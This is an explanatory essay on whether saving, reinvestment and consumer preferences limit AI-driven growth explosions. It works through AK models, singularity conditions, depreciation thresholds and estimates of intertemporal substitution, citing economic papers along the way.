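# Saving, Reinvestment and Consumer Demand as Limits on AI-Driven Growth Explosions

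## What a growth explosion is and why it needs investment

A growth explosion is a rise in economic growth to about ten times its present rate. The world economy now grows by around 3% a year, which doubles output in a little over 23 years. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for an explosion, output doubles in just over two and a half years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from wars or depressions, when output can grow very fast while only returning to its previous level.

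Economists study growth explosions because fairly ordinary growth models produce them once machines can do nearly all work. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked what such models imply for the "singularity" that technologists had been predicting, and a sizeable literature has followed. In most of these models, machines produce output, part of that output becomes more machines, and those produce more output. How fast this loop runs depends on how much of the output people reinvest. How much they would reinvest, and for how long, is in dispute.

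### Output, consumption and investment

Output, written Y, is everything an economy produces in a year, measured at constant prices. People consume some of it: meals, haircuts, a streaming subscription. The rest is investment, the output that serves production in later years, such as a factory, a robot or a data centre. Nothing falls outside these two uses, so

Y = C + I

where C is consumption and I is investment. The saving rate, s, is the share of output that people do not consume, which makes investment equal to sY. A single country can save without investing at home, by lending abroad, but the world as a whole has nobody to lend to. Government spending needs no third category either: a school meal is consumption and a new road is investment.

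Saving usually pays for machines through a bank, a pension fund or a company's retained profits, and the saver may never think about investment. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, uses the term "capital account" for the record of how saving pays for fixed assets and inventories. Inventories include goods that a firm made and could not sell, so these count as investment too. The identity between saving and investment therefore holds whatever people intend, but it does not guarantee that unconsumed output turns into anything useful.

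Capital, K, is the stock that investment builds up. Fixed assets, in BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), are produced assets that serve production repeatedly or continuously for more than a year, and they include structures, equipment and intellectual property products. An AI company's buildings, chips and software all belong here. Capital also loses value as it wears out or becomes obsolete. This loss is depreciation, and δ is the share of the stock that disappears in this way each year. Next year's capital is this year's plus investment minus depreciation:

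K (next year) = K + sY − δK

### Why growth is steady today

Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital and produces 50 units of output. People save 40% of the output, and 10% of the capital wears out each year. Investment is then 20, depreciation is 10, and the capital stock grows by 10% in the first year.

If the number of workers stays the same, that pace cannot last, because capital has diminishing returns. A second oven helps a baker less than the first did, and a fifth hardly helps at all. A common textbook formula makes output proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where L is labour. Under this formula, eight times the capital yields only twice the output, while depreciation becomes eight times as large. In the example, capital stops growing at about 283 units, when output is 71 and all 28 units of investment go to replacing what wears out.

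Real economies have avoided the standstill because technology keeps making workers more productive, which has much the same effect here as adding workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the models in this field, puts this productivity growth at about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. Capital can grow at the same pace as effective labour without running into diminishing returns, but it cannot grow faster for long. If a country saves more, its output grows faster for some years and reaches a higher level than it otherwise would, and then growth returns to the pace of effective labour.

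### How easily machines replace people

How much labour limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one good or input can replace another. If the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another, the quantity people buy of it rises by σ% relative to the other. For left and right shoes, σ is zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price.

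*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), the longer first version of their review, contrasts food, a less extreme case, with factory goods. Food substitutes poorly for other things, so when it was scarce, its price rose enough that people spent a larger share of their incomes on it. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones, and people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory goods as they became plentiful. When σ is below 1, the two goods are complements, and as one becomes plentiful, spending shifts to the one that is still scarce. When σ is above 1, spending shifts to the plentiful one.

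The same logic applies to production. Output depends on many tasks with an elasticity below 1 in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). With only two tasks and σ = 0.5, a simple version of their formula is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done. If both amounts are 2, output is 1. Now let machines take over the first task and do a hundred times as much of it. Output rises to 1.98. An infinite amount of the first task would give an output of 2 and no more, because people are still doing the second task at the old rate. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". For capital and labour as a whole, Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity today to be no higher than 1, and one recent estimate, by the economist Alwyn Young, is 0.4 to 0.5. While that remains so, extra machines pile up behind a shortage of people.

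### When machines can do the work

AI could remove the shortage by making machines a close substitute for people. In the extreme case machines can do every job, and output is the sum of what machines and people make:

Y = AK + BL

Here A is output per unit of capital and B is output per worker. Investment can add machines and cannot add people, so with enough saving the first term comes to dwarf the second. The labour share, the part of income that goes to wages, shrinks towards zero, and output comes close to

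Y = AK

Economists call this the AK model. Returns to capital no longer diminish, because each new oven now comes with a robot baker. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines one machine can build in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the same change in terms of labour, which becomes "accumulable", meaning that people can increase it by reinvesting output.

Putting Y = AK into the rule for capital gives an increase of sAK − δK each year. Divided by K, this is the growth rate:

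growth rate = sA − δ

The economy that starts with 100 units of capital has A = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. With a saving rate of 40%, it grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 10%, in the first year, as before, but growth now stays at 10% instead of fading. Capital passes 283 units, where it previously stopped growing, in the eleventh year and continues to grow. Growth of 10% a year is still well short of an explosion.

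These two numbers, together with an impatience ρ of 0.02, make up the example economy from here on. This impatience means that people count well-being a year from now for about 2% less than well-being today. It does not appear in the growth formula, but it matters once people choose s for themselves. The values were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not a forecast, though A = 0.5 is not outlandish. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, and Trammell and Korinek put US output in 2024 at $29 trillion, which works out to about 41 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. Human labour contributes a good deal to that output, so the figure for machines working alone could be quite different.

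### Exponential growth, accelerating growth and singularities

Growth at a constant percentage is exponential. Capital in the example economy grows this way, from 100 to 110, 121 and then 133. Exponential growth counts as an explosion if the percentage is high enough, because the 30% threshold concerns only the speed of growth.

Aghion and colleagues reserve the word "explosion" for two more dramatic cases. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. The AK model behaves like this if technology keeps raising A, because its growth rate, sA − δ, then rises as well. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. If the multiple keeps rising by one each year, one robot becomes 2, then 6, 24 and 120.

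A Type II explosion is a finite-time singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. If a quantity X starts at 0.5 and its yearly growth rate always equals X, then X = 1/(2 − t) after t years. X reaches 1 after one year, 2 after a year and a half, and 4 after a year and three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so X doubles infinitely many times before the end of the second year. Weaker feedback also produces a singularity. If the growth rate is X^φ, for any positive φ, and X starts at X₀, the singularity arrives at t = 1/(φX₀^φ). With X₀ = 0.5, lowering φ from 1 to 0.1 only delays the singularity from year 2 to about year 11.

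In these models the feedback typically comes from research. If machines do the research, better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and more machines improve technology faster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) separates a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research speeds up others, from an economic loop, in which higher output finances further research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti find a much slower explosion. Even if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in their model do not become infinite until around 2060, because the last weak links must be automated first.

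Basic physics rules out infinite output and eternal exponential growth, as Trammell and Korinek point out. The economy could still follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. A singularity date is therefore best read as a date by which the model must have stopped describing the economy well.

### What could keep growth bounded

All these paths assume continued investment. If the people of the example economy consumed everything they produced, their capital would shrink by 10% a year, however good the machines were. Many models assume that the saving rate s is constant. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) first proves a finite-time explosion for a fixed saving rule, then extends the proof to people who choose their own saving, provided the saving rate stays above some positive floor.

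Three main arguments hold that growth would stay bounded even with machines that can do most work. The first is that saving falls. People may choose to consume the gains, or, as *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) suggests, rapid automation may reduce the wages from which workers had been financing part of that automation. The second is that people become sated and stop buying more goods, because these add little or nothing to their well-being. The third is that spending moves to work that machines do not perform (the Baumol effect), so growth depends more and more on what Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to improve".

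Falling saving and satiation can have opposite effects on growth, because sated consumers who go on reinvesting make the economy grow faster. By the accounting identity, whatever people produce and do not consume is saving. Suppose the people of the example economy consume 30 of their 50 units of output and never want more than 30. In the first year they invest 20, as before. In the second year output is 55 and they invest 25, which raises the saving rate from 40% to 45%. In the third year the rate is about 52%. As the saving rate rises, growth climbs from 10% towards 40% a year.

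Satiation slows growth only if people also stop wanting to save, perhaps because they have no use for greater wealth, and let the machines wear out or stand idle. How strong this loss of interest must be depends on curvature, η, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. Trammell and Korinek find that if A grows at a steady rate and η stays below some fixed ceiling, saving cannot fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating. For saving to fall that quickly, η must rise without limit as people get richer, which means they are approaching satiation.

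## How large a share of output must be reinvested

Suppose people save the same share of output every year, whatever return they earn. Real savers adjust to returns, but assuming a fixed share makes it easier to see how saving affects growth. That effect depends heavily on whether technology stands still or improves as the economy grows.

### With fixed technology

Since growth under full automation is sA − δ, the saving rate decides everything for given machines. In the example economy, where A = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, saving 20% of output pays only for replacing the machines that wear out, so growth is zero. Saving 50% gives growth of 15% a year, and saving 80% gives 30%, the threshold for an explosion. Rearranging the formula gives the saving rate that a growth rate g requires:

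s = (g + δ) / A

The example economy has fairly productive machines. With values nearer today's, such as A = 1/3 and δ = 0.05, an economy that saves 20% grows by only 1.7% a year, which is slower than the world economy grows now, even though machines do all the work. Growth of 30% would need a saving rate of 105%, which is impossible. If A is instead 0.41, the present American ratio of output to capital, saving 20% gives growth of 3.2%, and growth of 30% needs a saving rate of about 85%.

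Trammell and Korinek conclude that output grows rapidly under full automation unless the saving rate is negligible or A is very low. These figures suggest that growth may not be rapid even under less extreme conditions, since a saving rate of 20% is not negligible and an A of 1/3 is not far below the current US value.

The required saving rate therefore depends heavily on how productive capital would be once it replaced people, and there are reasons to expect an A above 1/3. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computer hardware able to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per digital worker. If each digital worker produces as much as an average American worker, growth of 30% needs a saving rate of only 20%, in line with past rates in Western countries. This ignores depreciation, and if 30% of the capital wears out each year, the required rate doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries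 have reached. Both results correspond to an A of about 1.5.

The $15,000 figure is uncertain, however, because it relies on a middle estimate of how much computation the brain performs and leaves out the cost of robot bodies. If the brain estimate were ten times higher, a digital worker would cost $150,000, and 30% growth would require reinvesting all output even before depreciation. Falling hardware prices would reduce the required share. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of roughly two and a half years for these prices.

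*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online analysis from 2026, estimates how fast the economy could grow if people reinvested all output, machines did all the work and technology otherwise stayed the same. It uses American data on what 398 industries buy from one another, how much equipment each needs and how fast that equipment wears out. With factories running their current hours, and with the cost of robots and computers included, the economy could grow by at most about 75% a year. Costlier mining and energy, together with construction delays, reduce this to about 57%.

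These rates are far above what an A of 1/3 allows, mainly because the economy's composition changes. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. The present capital stock includes many houses, shops and offices that do little to produce more capital, while the fastest-growing economy concentrates on goods used to produce more capital. The same analysis finds that moving the American economy to this composition would take several years.

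In an AK economy, the share of net output (output after replacing worn-out capital) that people must reinvest equals the growth rate divided by the maximum growth rate. If the maximum is 57% a year, growth of 30% takes about 58% of net output. If factories ran every hour of the week, the maximum would be about 160% and the required share about 28%. Estimates of the saving an explosion requires range from an ordinary Western rate to more than 100% of output, and nearly all of the difference comes from assumptions about A, the output per unit of capital.

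Better technology can also make up for low saving, because growth depends on s and A only through their product. With δ = 0.05, an economy that saves 20% grows 30% a year once A rises from 1/3 to 1.75. That takes 84 years if A improves by 2% a year and 17 years if it improves by 10% a year.

### Slightly diminishing returns

The formula sA − δ holds only if ten times the machines make exactly ten times the output. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a think-tank essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this a "knife edge" assumption. If output is proportional to K^α, then α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. The AK model requires α to be exactly 1. If α is even a little lower, returns diminish and growth eventually fades.

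With α below 1, growth in this model does eventually stop, but that can take a very long time. If the example economy saves 80% of output and α is 0.95 instead of 1, growth starts at 30% a year. It is still about 26% when the capital stock is ten times as large, and 18% when it is a thousand times as large. Growth stops only when capital has multiplied about a trillionfold, and some other constraint would surely have mattered before then.

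The income share of land and other natural resources also suggests an α of about 0.95. Trammell and Korinek put that share below 5%. They show that if technology improves at a steady rate, long-run growth equals that rate divided by 1 − α. Technology that improves by 1% a year therefore supports annual growth of 1.5% if α is 1/3 and 20% if α is 0.95.

This long-run growth rate does not depend on the saving rate, as in the ordinary growth model without AI. But the economy approaches it slowly. With 10% depreciation, the gap between the ratio of capital to output and its long-run level halves about every 46 years, so growth would still depend a good deal on how much people save for several generations.

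### When more capital improves technology

So far technology has either stood still or improved at a pace of its own. If machines also do research, the pace depends on how many machines there are. To keep A for output per unit of capital, let T stand for the level of technology. In Trammell and Korinek's model,

Y = T × K^α

growth rate of T = c × K^ξ / T^β

where c is a constant. The exponent ξ measures how much capital speeds up research: 1% more capital makes technology improve ξ% faster. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find: when technology is 1% better, further progress is β% slower.

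Now suppose capital stays proportional to output, so that K = vY for some constant v. Replacing Y with T × K^α gives

K = (vT)^(1/(1 − α))

A 1% improvement in technology therefore leads to more than 1% extra capital. Output rises by 1% directly, part of the extra output becomes capital, and this raises output again. With α = 1/3 the total increase in capital is 1.5%, and with α = 0.95 it is 20%. Putting this expression into the research equation gives

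growth rate of T = constant × T^(ξ/(1 − α) − β)

If the exponent on T is positive, the model has a finite-time singularity. Trammell and Korinek call such growth hyperbolic. The condition for it is

ξ / (1 − α) > β

The left side is the boost that a 1% improvement in technology gives to research through extra capital. The right side is the drag from ideas becoming harder to find. When the two are equal, growth is exponential. When the drag is larger, growth fades unless something else, such as a rising population, sustains it.

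The saving rate does not appear in the condition. It affects v, because people who save more hold more capital per unit of output, and v is part of the constant. A larger constant makes the singularity arrive sooner, but no positive value of the constant can change the sign of the exponent.

This derivation has a gap. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, so if s is fixed and growth accelerates without limit, output must grow faster than capital rather than in proportion to it. The condition is nevertheless correct. Aghion and colleagues published a proof, but Trammell found an error in it and supplied a valid but longer one. A short proof appeared in a note by Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced this proof when Charles Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, gave it the problem as a test.

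The proof replaces capital with k = K^(1 − α) and technology with a = T^β. Leaving depreciation aside, k then rises each year by an amount proportional to a^(1/β), and a rises by an amount proportional to k^(ξ/(1 − α)). The product of the two exponents is ξ/((1 − α)β), which Jones calls the "loop gain". If it is above 1, the yearly increase in a is eventually at least proportional to a raised to some power greater than 1, which is enough for a singularity. The saving rate enters only as a multiplier on the growth of k.

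Erdil and Besiroglu use an equivalent version of the condition, α + ξ/β > 1, and take ξ/β to be about 0.32, based on work on research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. An explosion then needs α to be above 0.68. Today's α of about a third is well short of that, but an economy in which machines do all the work, with α near 0.95, would easily exceed it. Research therefore makes an explosion possible across a fairly broad range of α, rather than only at a knife edge.

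The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that 0.32 would last, and expects the return on research to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. Bloom and colleagues' estimate already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, so this would have to be a further decline, and the foundation's essay does not estimate how fast it would happen. The objection has some force in the very long run, because Trammell and Korinek note that β must eventually rise without bound if the stock of possible technologies is finite. That could stop growth at some very high level of technology without preventing an explosion before then.

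### How saving sets the date

A simpler loop shows how much the saving rate affects timing. Let output be 0.5 × K^1.5, so that a fourfold increase in capital doubles what each unit of capital produces. This is shorthand for technology that improves as the economy grows. Start at K = 1 and ignore depreciation. The numbers are illustrative and come from no published model. Capital then increases each year by

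0.5 × s × K^1.5

The quantity 1/√K starts at 1 and falls by a constant 0.25s a year. It reaches zero after 4/s years, at which point K is infinite and the singularity occurs. That takes 20 years if the saving rate s is 20%, 10 years if it is 40%, and 80 years if it is 5%.

The theorem holds whether the approach takes 10 years or 80, but the difference matters for most other purposes. A slow approach leaves more time for governments to intervene or for resources to run short, and the loop may never get far enough to produce impressive growth. The saving rate also affects initial growth. Capital starts out growing at 20% a year with a saving rate of 40%, but at only 2.5% a year with a saving rate of 5%.

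### Depreciation and the threshold it creates

Now let 10% of the capital wear out each year. The growth rate of capital becomes

0.5 × s × √K − 0.1

At K = 1 this is positive only if s is above 0.2. An economy that saves 15% begins with its capital shrinking by 2.5% a year. In this loop, less capital also means less output from each remaining unit, so the feedback that produces a singularity when saving is above the threshold makes this decline worse.

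| Saving rate | Singularity without depreciation | Singularity with 10% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 years | never |
| 20% | 20 years | never |
| 25% | 16 years | 32 years |
| 40% | 10 years | 14 years |
| 80% | 5 years | 6 years |

At a saving rate of exactly 20%, capital stays at its starting level. Depreciation delays the singularity a great deal when the saving rate is just above 20%, but has little effect when the rate is high.

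Published results can contain such a threshold without mentioning saving. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a singularity for capital that increases by rK^ζ − δK a year, assuming that ζ is above 1 and r is above δ. In the example, r is 0.5s, so the second assumption requires people to save more than 20% of output. The paper's formula also puts an upper limit on the time to the singularity. At a saving rate of 40%, the limit is 20 years and the exact time is 14 years.

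The threshold falls as the economy grows, so a high saving rate may be necessary only for a while. At K = 4, each unit of capital produces twice as much as at K = 1, and any saving rate above 10% keeps the loop going. An economy that saves 40% reaches K = 4 in about eight years. It could then cut its saving rate to 11% and still reach a singularity, though much later than if it had kept saving 40%.

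### Why ideas can remove the threshold

The shorthand loop ties technology to the current amount of capital, which implies that closing a chip factory also erases some knowledge of how to make better chips. In Jones's model, depreciation reduces the stock of machines but not the stock of ideas. The proof therefore still holds with depreciation, because at any saving rate above zero, technology keeps improving until investment exceeds the wear on machines.

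An example makes the mechanism clearer. Let α, ξ and β all be one half, which satisfies the condition for hyperbolic growth, and let

Y = 0.5 × T × √K

growth rate of T = 0.02 × √K / √T

Capital (K) and technology (T) both start at 1, and 10% of the capital wears out each year. If people save 10% of output, investment in the first year is 0.05 and depreciation is 0.1, so capital shrinks, as it would in the shorthand loop. After 28 years it has fallen to about 55% of its starting level, but slow, continuous research has made technology about 50% better. Because output is now higher than at the start and there is less capital to replace, investment has caught up with depreciation. Capital regains its original level after about 68 years, and the singularity arrives after roughly 280.

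Diminishing returns make an explosion easier here, although they usually count against one. When capital is scarce, each remaining machine is especially productive, which stops the decline in capital before research dies out. Without diminishing returns, there can again be a minimum saving rate. If output in the same example is 0.5 × T × K, research lowers the required saving rate from 20% to just under 8% but does not remove the requirement. At a saving rate of 5%, capital shrinks towards zero with technology only about 70% better than at the start, when it would have to be four times as good for capital to start growing. People who carried on working would prevent this collapse, because their output would pay for some new machines every year and research would never stop.

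Data, like ideas, are a durable input that could play this part. In *Data-Driven Automation*, economic activity generates data as a by-product, and AI systems trained on the data make capital more productive and automate more tasks. Because the data in the model do not wear out, growth still explodes even if capital depreciates quickly, tasks are strong complements and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. Permanence is a stronger assumption for data than for ideas, since a record of how a firm handled its invoices may be of little use once the firm changes its software. If the stock of useful data shrank without new economic activity, a minimum level of saving could matter again.

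### If saving falls as output rises

A constant saving rate is convenient but not very plausible for an economy that becomes thousands of times richer. Suppose instead that s falls in proportion to output to the power −θ. With θ = 0 it stays constant. With θ = 1 it halves whenever output doubles, so the amount people invest never rises. Let output be proportional to K^(1 + ε), where ε measures how far returns to capital exceed the constant returns of the AK model. Investment is sY, so leaving depreciation aside, capital increases each year by an amount proportional to

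K^((1 + ε)(1 − θ))

A singularity needs this exponent to be above 1. It therefore survives unless

θ ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

In the earlier loop ε is 0.5, so θ must be at least 1/3 to prevent the singularity. A thousandfold rise in output must then cut the saving rate to a tenth of its original level or less, for example from 40% to 4%. If the rate fell only to 10%, θ would be about 0.2, and from K = 1 the singularity would still arrive, after 25 years instead of 10. It would arrive even though the saving rate heads towards zero, so this simple loop does not need the positive floor on saving that *Data-Driven Automation* relies on.

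Preventing a singularity does not necessarily prevent a growth explosion. When θ is exactly 1/3, capital grows exponentially. Starting from a saving rate of 40%, and without depreciation, output grows by about 35% a year and multiplies a thousandfold in 23 years. To keep growth within more ordinary bounds, saving has to fall faster or depreciation has to offset some of the investment. With θ = 1/2 and 10% depreciation, the same economy stops growing when output reaches 64 times its starting level and the saving rate has fallen to 5%.

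When increasing returns are weaker, a smaller fall in the saving rate is enough to prevent the explosion. If ε is 0.32, the rough figure implied by Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers when α is 1, the saving rate must fall to about 19% of its original level by the time output has risen a thousandfold. If ε is 0.1, it need only fall to 53% of that level. An economy that began by saving 40% of output would then avoid the singularity if it were saving 21% by that point and the rate continued to fall at the same pace relative to output.

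## Whether people would choose to save enough

People who earn 40% a year on their savings may well save a different share of output from people who earn 4%. To predict how saving responds to returns, economists usually model a single household that weighs consumption now against consumption later. Using one household to represent everyone hides differences between savers. They also assume that all saving pays for new capital, but this can be false in a slump.

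### The rule for consumption growth

In the standard formula, the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to c^(−η), where c is consumption and η is curvature. Doubling consumption reduces that value by half when η is 1, by three quarters when η is 2 and by fifteen sixteenths when η is 4.

Suppose someone saves one more unit this year at a return r. Giving it up costs c₀^(−η) in well-being. Next year the saver has 1 + r units, each worth c₁^(−η), and impatience divides this by 1 + ρ. If the gain is larger than the cost, the person should save more. Doing so lowers consumption this year and raises it next year, until gain and cost are equal:

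(c₁/c₀)^η = (1 + r) / (1 + ρ)

If people can adjust their saving continuously instead of once a year, this becomes the rule that economists call the Euler equation:

growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ) / η

In the example economy, a unit of capital produces 0.5 units a year and loses 0.1 to depreciation, so the return is 40%. Subtracting impatience of 2% leaves 38%, and dividing by η gives the growth rate. Consumption, capital and output all grow at this rate, so the earlier formula s = (g + δ)/A gives the saving rate that people choose. With η = 1 the economy grows by 38% a year and people save 96% of output. With η = 2 it grows by 19% and they save 58%, and with η = 4 it grows by 9.5% and they save 39%. (Adjusting only once a year would change these numbers a little. For η = 2, growth would be 17%.)

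The same machines therefore produce an explosion or merely fast growth, depending on η. If η is 0.95 or lower, no plan is best, because people can always do better by postponing consumption further.

For the example economy, the chosen saving rate simplifies to 20% + 76%/η. The first 20% replaces capital that wears out, and the rest is positive however large η is. People whose return exceeds their impatience want their consumption to grow, which they cannot achieve with a shrinking stock of machines. With fixed technology, a fixed saving rate can be too low to replace worn-out machines, but these households would not choose such a rate.

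### Why a higher return can lower saving

A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, which encourages saving. It also makes savers richer, so they can consume more now and later. Which effect is stronger depends on η.

Suppose someone has 100 units to divide between youth and old age, no other income and no impatience. If savings earn nothing, this person saves 50. Now suppose savings quadruple by old age. With η = 1, the person still saves 50. With η = 2, saving falls to 33, which provides 133 units of consumption in old age. With η = 0.5, saving rises to 80.

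In an economy that runs on machines, better machines raise income as well as the return on saving. If A doubles from 0.5 to 1 in the example economy and η is 2, people consume 46 units in the first year instead of 21, and the saving rate falls from 58% to 54%. Growth still rises from 19% to 44%, because each unit saved adds twice as much to output.

### When technology keeps improving

Now let A rise by a steady percentage every year. Trammell and Korinek calculate how much one unit of savings becomes after t years if the saver reinvests everything. Ignoring depreciation, it becomes

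R = e^((A₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

where A₀ is the initial output per unit of capital and g is the growth rate of A. The exponent itself grows exponentially. Under the Euler equation, consumption rises in proportion to R^(1/η), apart from a correction for impatience. A constant η therefore divides the exponent by a fixed number, which slows the acceleration but cannot stop it. The same is true if η varies but stays below some ceiling.

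If people saved so little that consumption never grew by more than 5% a year, and η were 10, a return of 52% would be enough to make extra saving worthwhile. Of that, 50% would make up for the falling value of additional consumption and 2% for impatience. In the example economy with A rising by 2% a year, the return passes 52% after about 11 years. From then on everyone would gain by saving more, so the low saving could not last.

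A high η can still delay an explosion for a long time. Consumption growth in this economy reaches 30% a year after about 18 years if η is 2, 49 years if η is 4 and 125 years if η is 20.

The saving rate settles down along the way. Output is AK, so it grows at the rate g + sA − δ. Consumption grows at (A − δ − ρ)/η. If people are to go on consuming a steady share of output, the two rates must be equal, which gives

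s = 1/η + (δ − g − (δ + ρ)/η) / A

As A rises, the second term shrinks towards zero. For η above 1, the saving rate therefore tends to 1/η, which is half of output if η is 2 and a quarter if η is 4. The share people save may fall, but not to zero, and a fixed share of output is enough for growth to keep accelerating.

### When saving also improves technology

In Trammell and Korinek's argument, A rises by itself. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia study households that choose how much to save when A depends on what the economy produces. As the previous section described, output in their model generates data, which lead to more automation and then more output. In the basic version, data from a task improve machines only at that task.

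With a fixed capital stock, this loop is slow. The share of tasks that people perform falls only as a power of time, so some human work remains for a long time. Full automation can also fail if tasks substitute for one another too easily, because capital then goes to tasks that already have plenty of data, and people keep the others. Data that are useful across tasks can overcome this problem.

Letting households accumulate capital changes the outcome. In Proposition 7, Farboodi, Koh and Xia prove that there is then a feasible and optimal path on which output and consumption become infinite in finite time, with every task automated. Their proof relies on the assumptions that all tasks are alike and that data from one task are useless for another.

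The first part of the proof takes saving as given. Let D be the stock of data and ν the return to data, so that 1% more data makes capital ν% more productive. Close to full automation, the model reduces to

Y = D^ν × K

yearly increase in D = Y

yearly increase in K = sY − δK

A lemma in the appendix requires the saving rate to stay above some positive floor from some date onwards. People always produce something, so data accumulate until machines are productive enough for investment to outpace depreciation. From then on, each new unit of data comes with a minimum amount of new capital, so the capital stock K eventually exceeds some fixed fraction of the data stock D. Output is then at least a constant multiple of D^(1 + ν). Since output is also the yearly increase in D, D reaches a singularity for any positive ν.

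The second part shows that households would keep saving above such a floor. Farboodi, Koh and Xia guess that the saving rate tends to a constant s and check whether that is consistent with the Euler equation. Near the singularity the return is so high that impatience and depreciation hardly matter. Consumption then grows at about D^ν/η. Capital and data both grow at about sD^ν, so output grows at (1 + ν)sD^ν. Consumption and output must grow at the same rate, which gives

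s = 1 / ((1 + ν)η)

With η = 2 and ν = 0.5, households save a third of output. If A rose at a steady pace, they would save 1/η, or half. They save less here because data now contribute part of the growth in output, so less of it has to come from capital. The saving rate is positive, so the lemma applies.

This proof shows that one optimal path leads to a singularity, but other paths might not. It also assumes that η is constant. Given that assumption, the result is fairly general, because the formula for s holds even if the feedback does not come from data. For example, it applies to the illustrative loop in which output is 0.5 × K^1.5, if savers earn the average output per unit of capital and there is no impatience or depreciation. The saving rate is then 1/(1.5η), and the singularity arrives after 6η years, which is 12 years if η is 2, 24 if it is 4 and 60 if it is 10.

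### When extra consumption loses its value faster

The exception to all this is an η that rises without limit as people get richer. Exponential utility is the simplest example. It makes the value of an extra unit of consumption proportional to e^(−γc), where γ is a constant, so each added unit of consumption reduces the value of the next by the same percentage. Curvature is then

η = γc

and the Euler equation becomes

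growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ) / (γc)

Multiplying both sides by c shows that consumption increases by (r − ρ)/γ each year. If the return r is constant, this increase is also constant, so the growth rate falls towards zero as consumption rises.

If γ is 0.1 in the example economy, people with exponential utility start by consuming 30.5 of their 50 units of output and saving the other 39%. Their saving rate and the initial growth rate of 9.5% are the same as with a constant η of 4. But under exponential utility, consumption rises by 3.8 units every year and capital by 9.5 units. After 50 years, capital has grown from 100 units to 575, growth has slowed to 1.7% a year and the saving rate has fallen to 23%. With η constant at 4, capital would have grown about a hundredfold. Under exponential utility, the saving rate keeps falling towards 20%, which is just enough to replace worn-out machines.

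Higher returns hardly help, because the yearly addition to capital is always below 1/γ, or 10 units in this example. *An Arbitrarily Precise Global Closed Form Approximation for the Neoclassical Growth Model* (2026) uses the saving equation that exponential utility implies in an ordinary growth model with diminishing returns, and the same ceiling applies there. In that model the yearly addition also shrinks as people get richer, whereas in the example economy it stays at 9.5 units.

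If A rises by 2% a year, consumption in the example economy eventually grows by 2% a year too. Capital levels off at about 500 units, and the saving rate falls towards zero because replacing machines takes a shrinking share of output as they improve. Satiation lowers saving here because people have little use for the extra consumption that more capital would bring.

Only a very strong form of satiation does this. In the example with constant A, consumption rises about sevenfold in 50 years, and the value of an extra unit of consumption falls by a factor of about 180 million. With η constant at 4, the same rise would reduce that value by a factor of about 2,700. A ceiling on well-being is not enough either. Under the standard formula, well-being also approaches a ceiling whenever η is above 1, yet growth still accelerates as A rises.

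Preferences less extreme than exponential utility can prevent a singularity, however. Let ε again measure how far returns to capital exceed constant returns, so that the saving rate s tends to 1/((1 + ε)η). If η rises in proportion to consumption to the power θ, s eventually falls in proportion to output to the power −θ. As shown in the previous section, this prevents a singularity if θ is at least ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.5, η must rise at least tenfold as consumption rises a thousandfold, for example from 2 to 20. With ε = 0.1, a rise from 2 to about 3.7 is enough. If η rises more slowly than this, it does not prevent the singularity, even if it rises without limit.

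### Estimates of curvature

Economists usually estimate 1/η, which they call the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. It measures how many percentage points faster consumption grows when the expected return is one percentage point higher. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2013) collected 2,735 estimates from 169 published studies covering 104 countries. The average is 0.5, which implies an η of 2, but national averages range from 0.1 in Sweden to 0.9 in Japan, with the United States at 0.6.

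The true average is probably lower. Theory rules out a negative value, so researchers who find one tend to discard it as a fluke, but they have no such reason to discard estimates that are too high. Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, found that the less precise estimates in this collection are larger, which is what such selection would produce. After correcting for this, the average is about zero in studies of whole economies and 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own financial assets. Asset owners are probably the relevant group, because people without assets have little chance to respond to returns. Havranek concludes that the evidence does not support values above 0.8.

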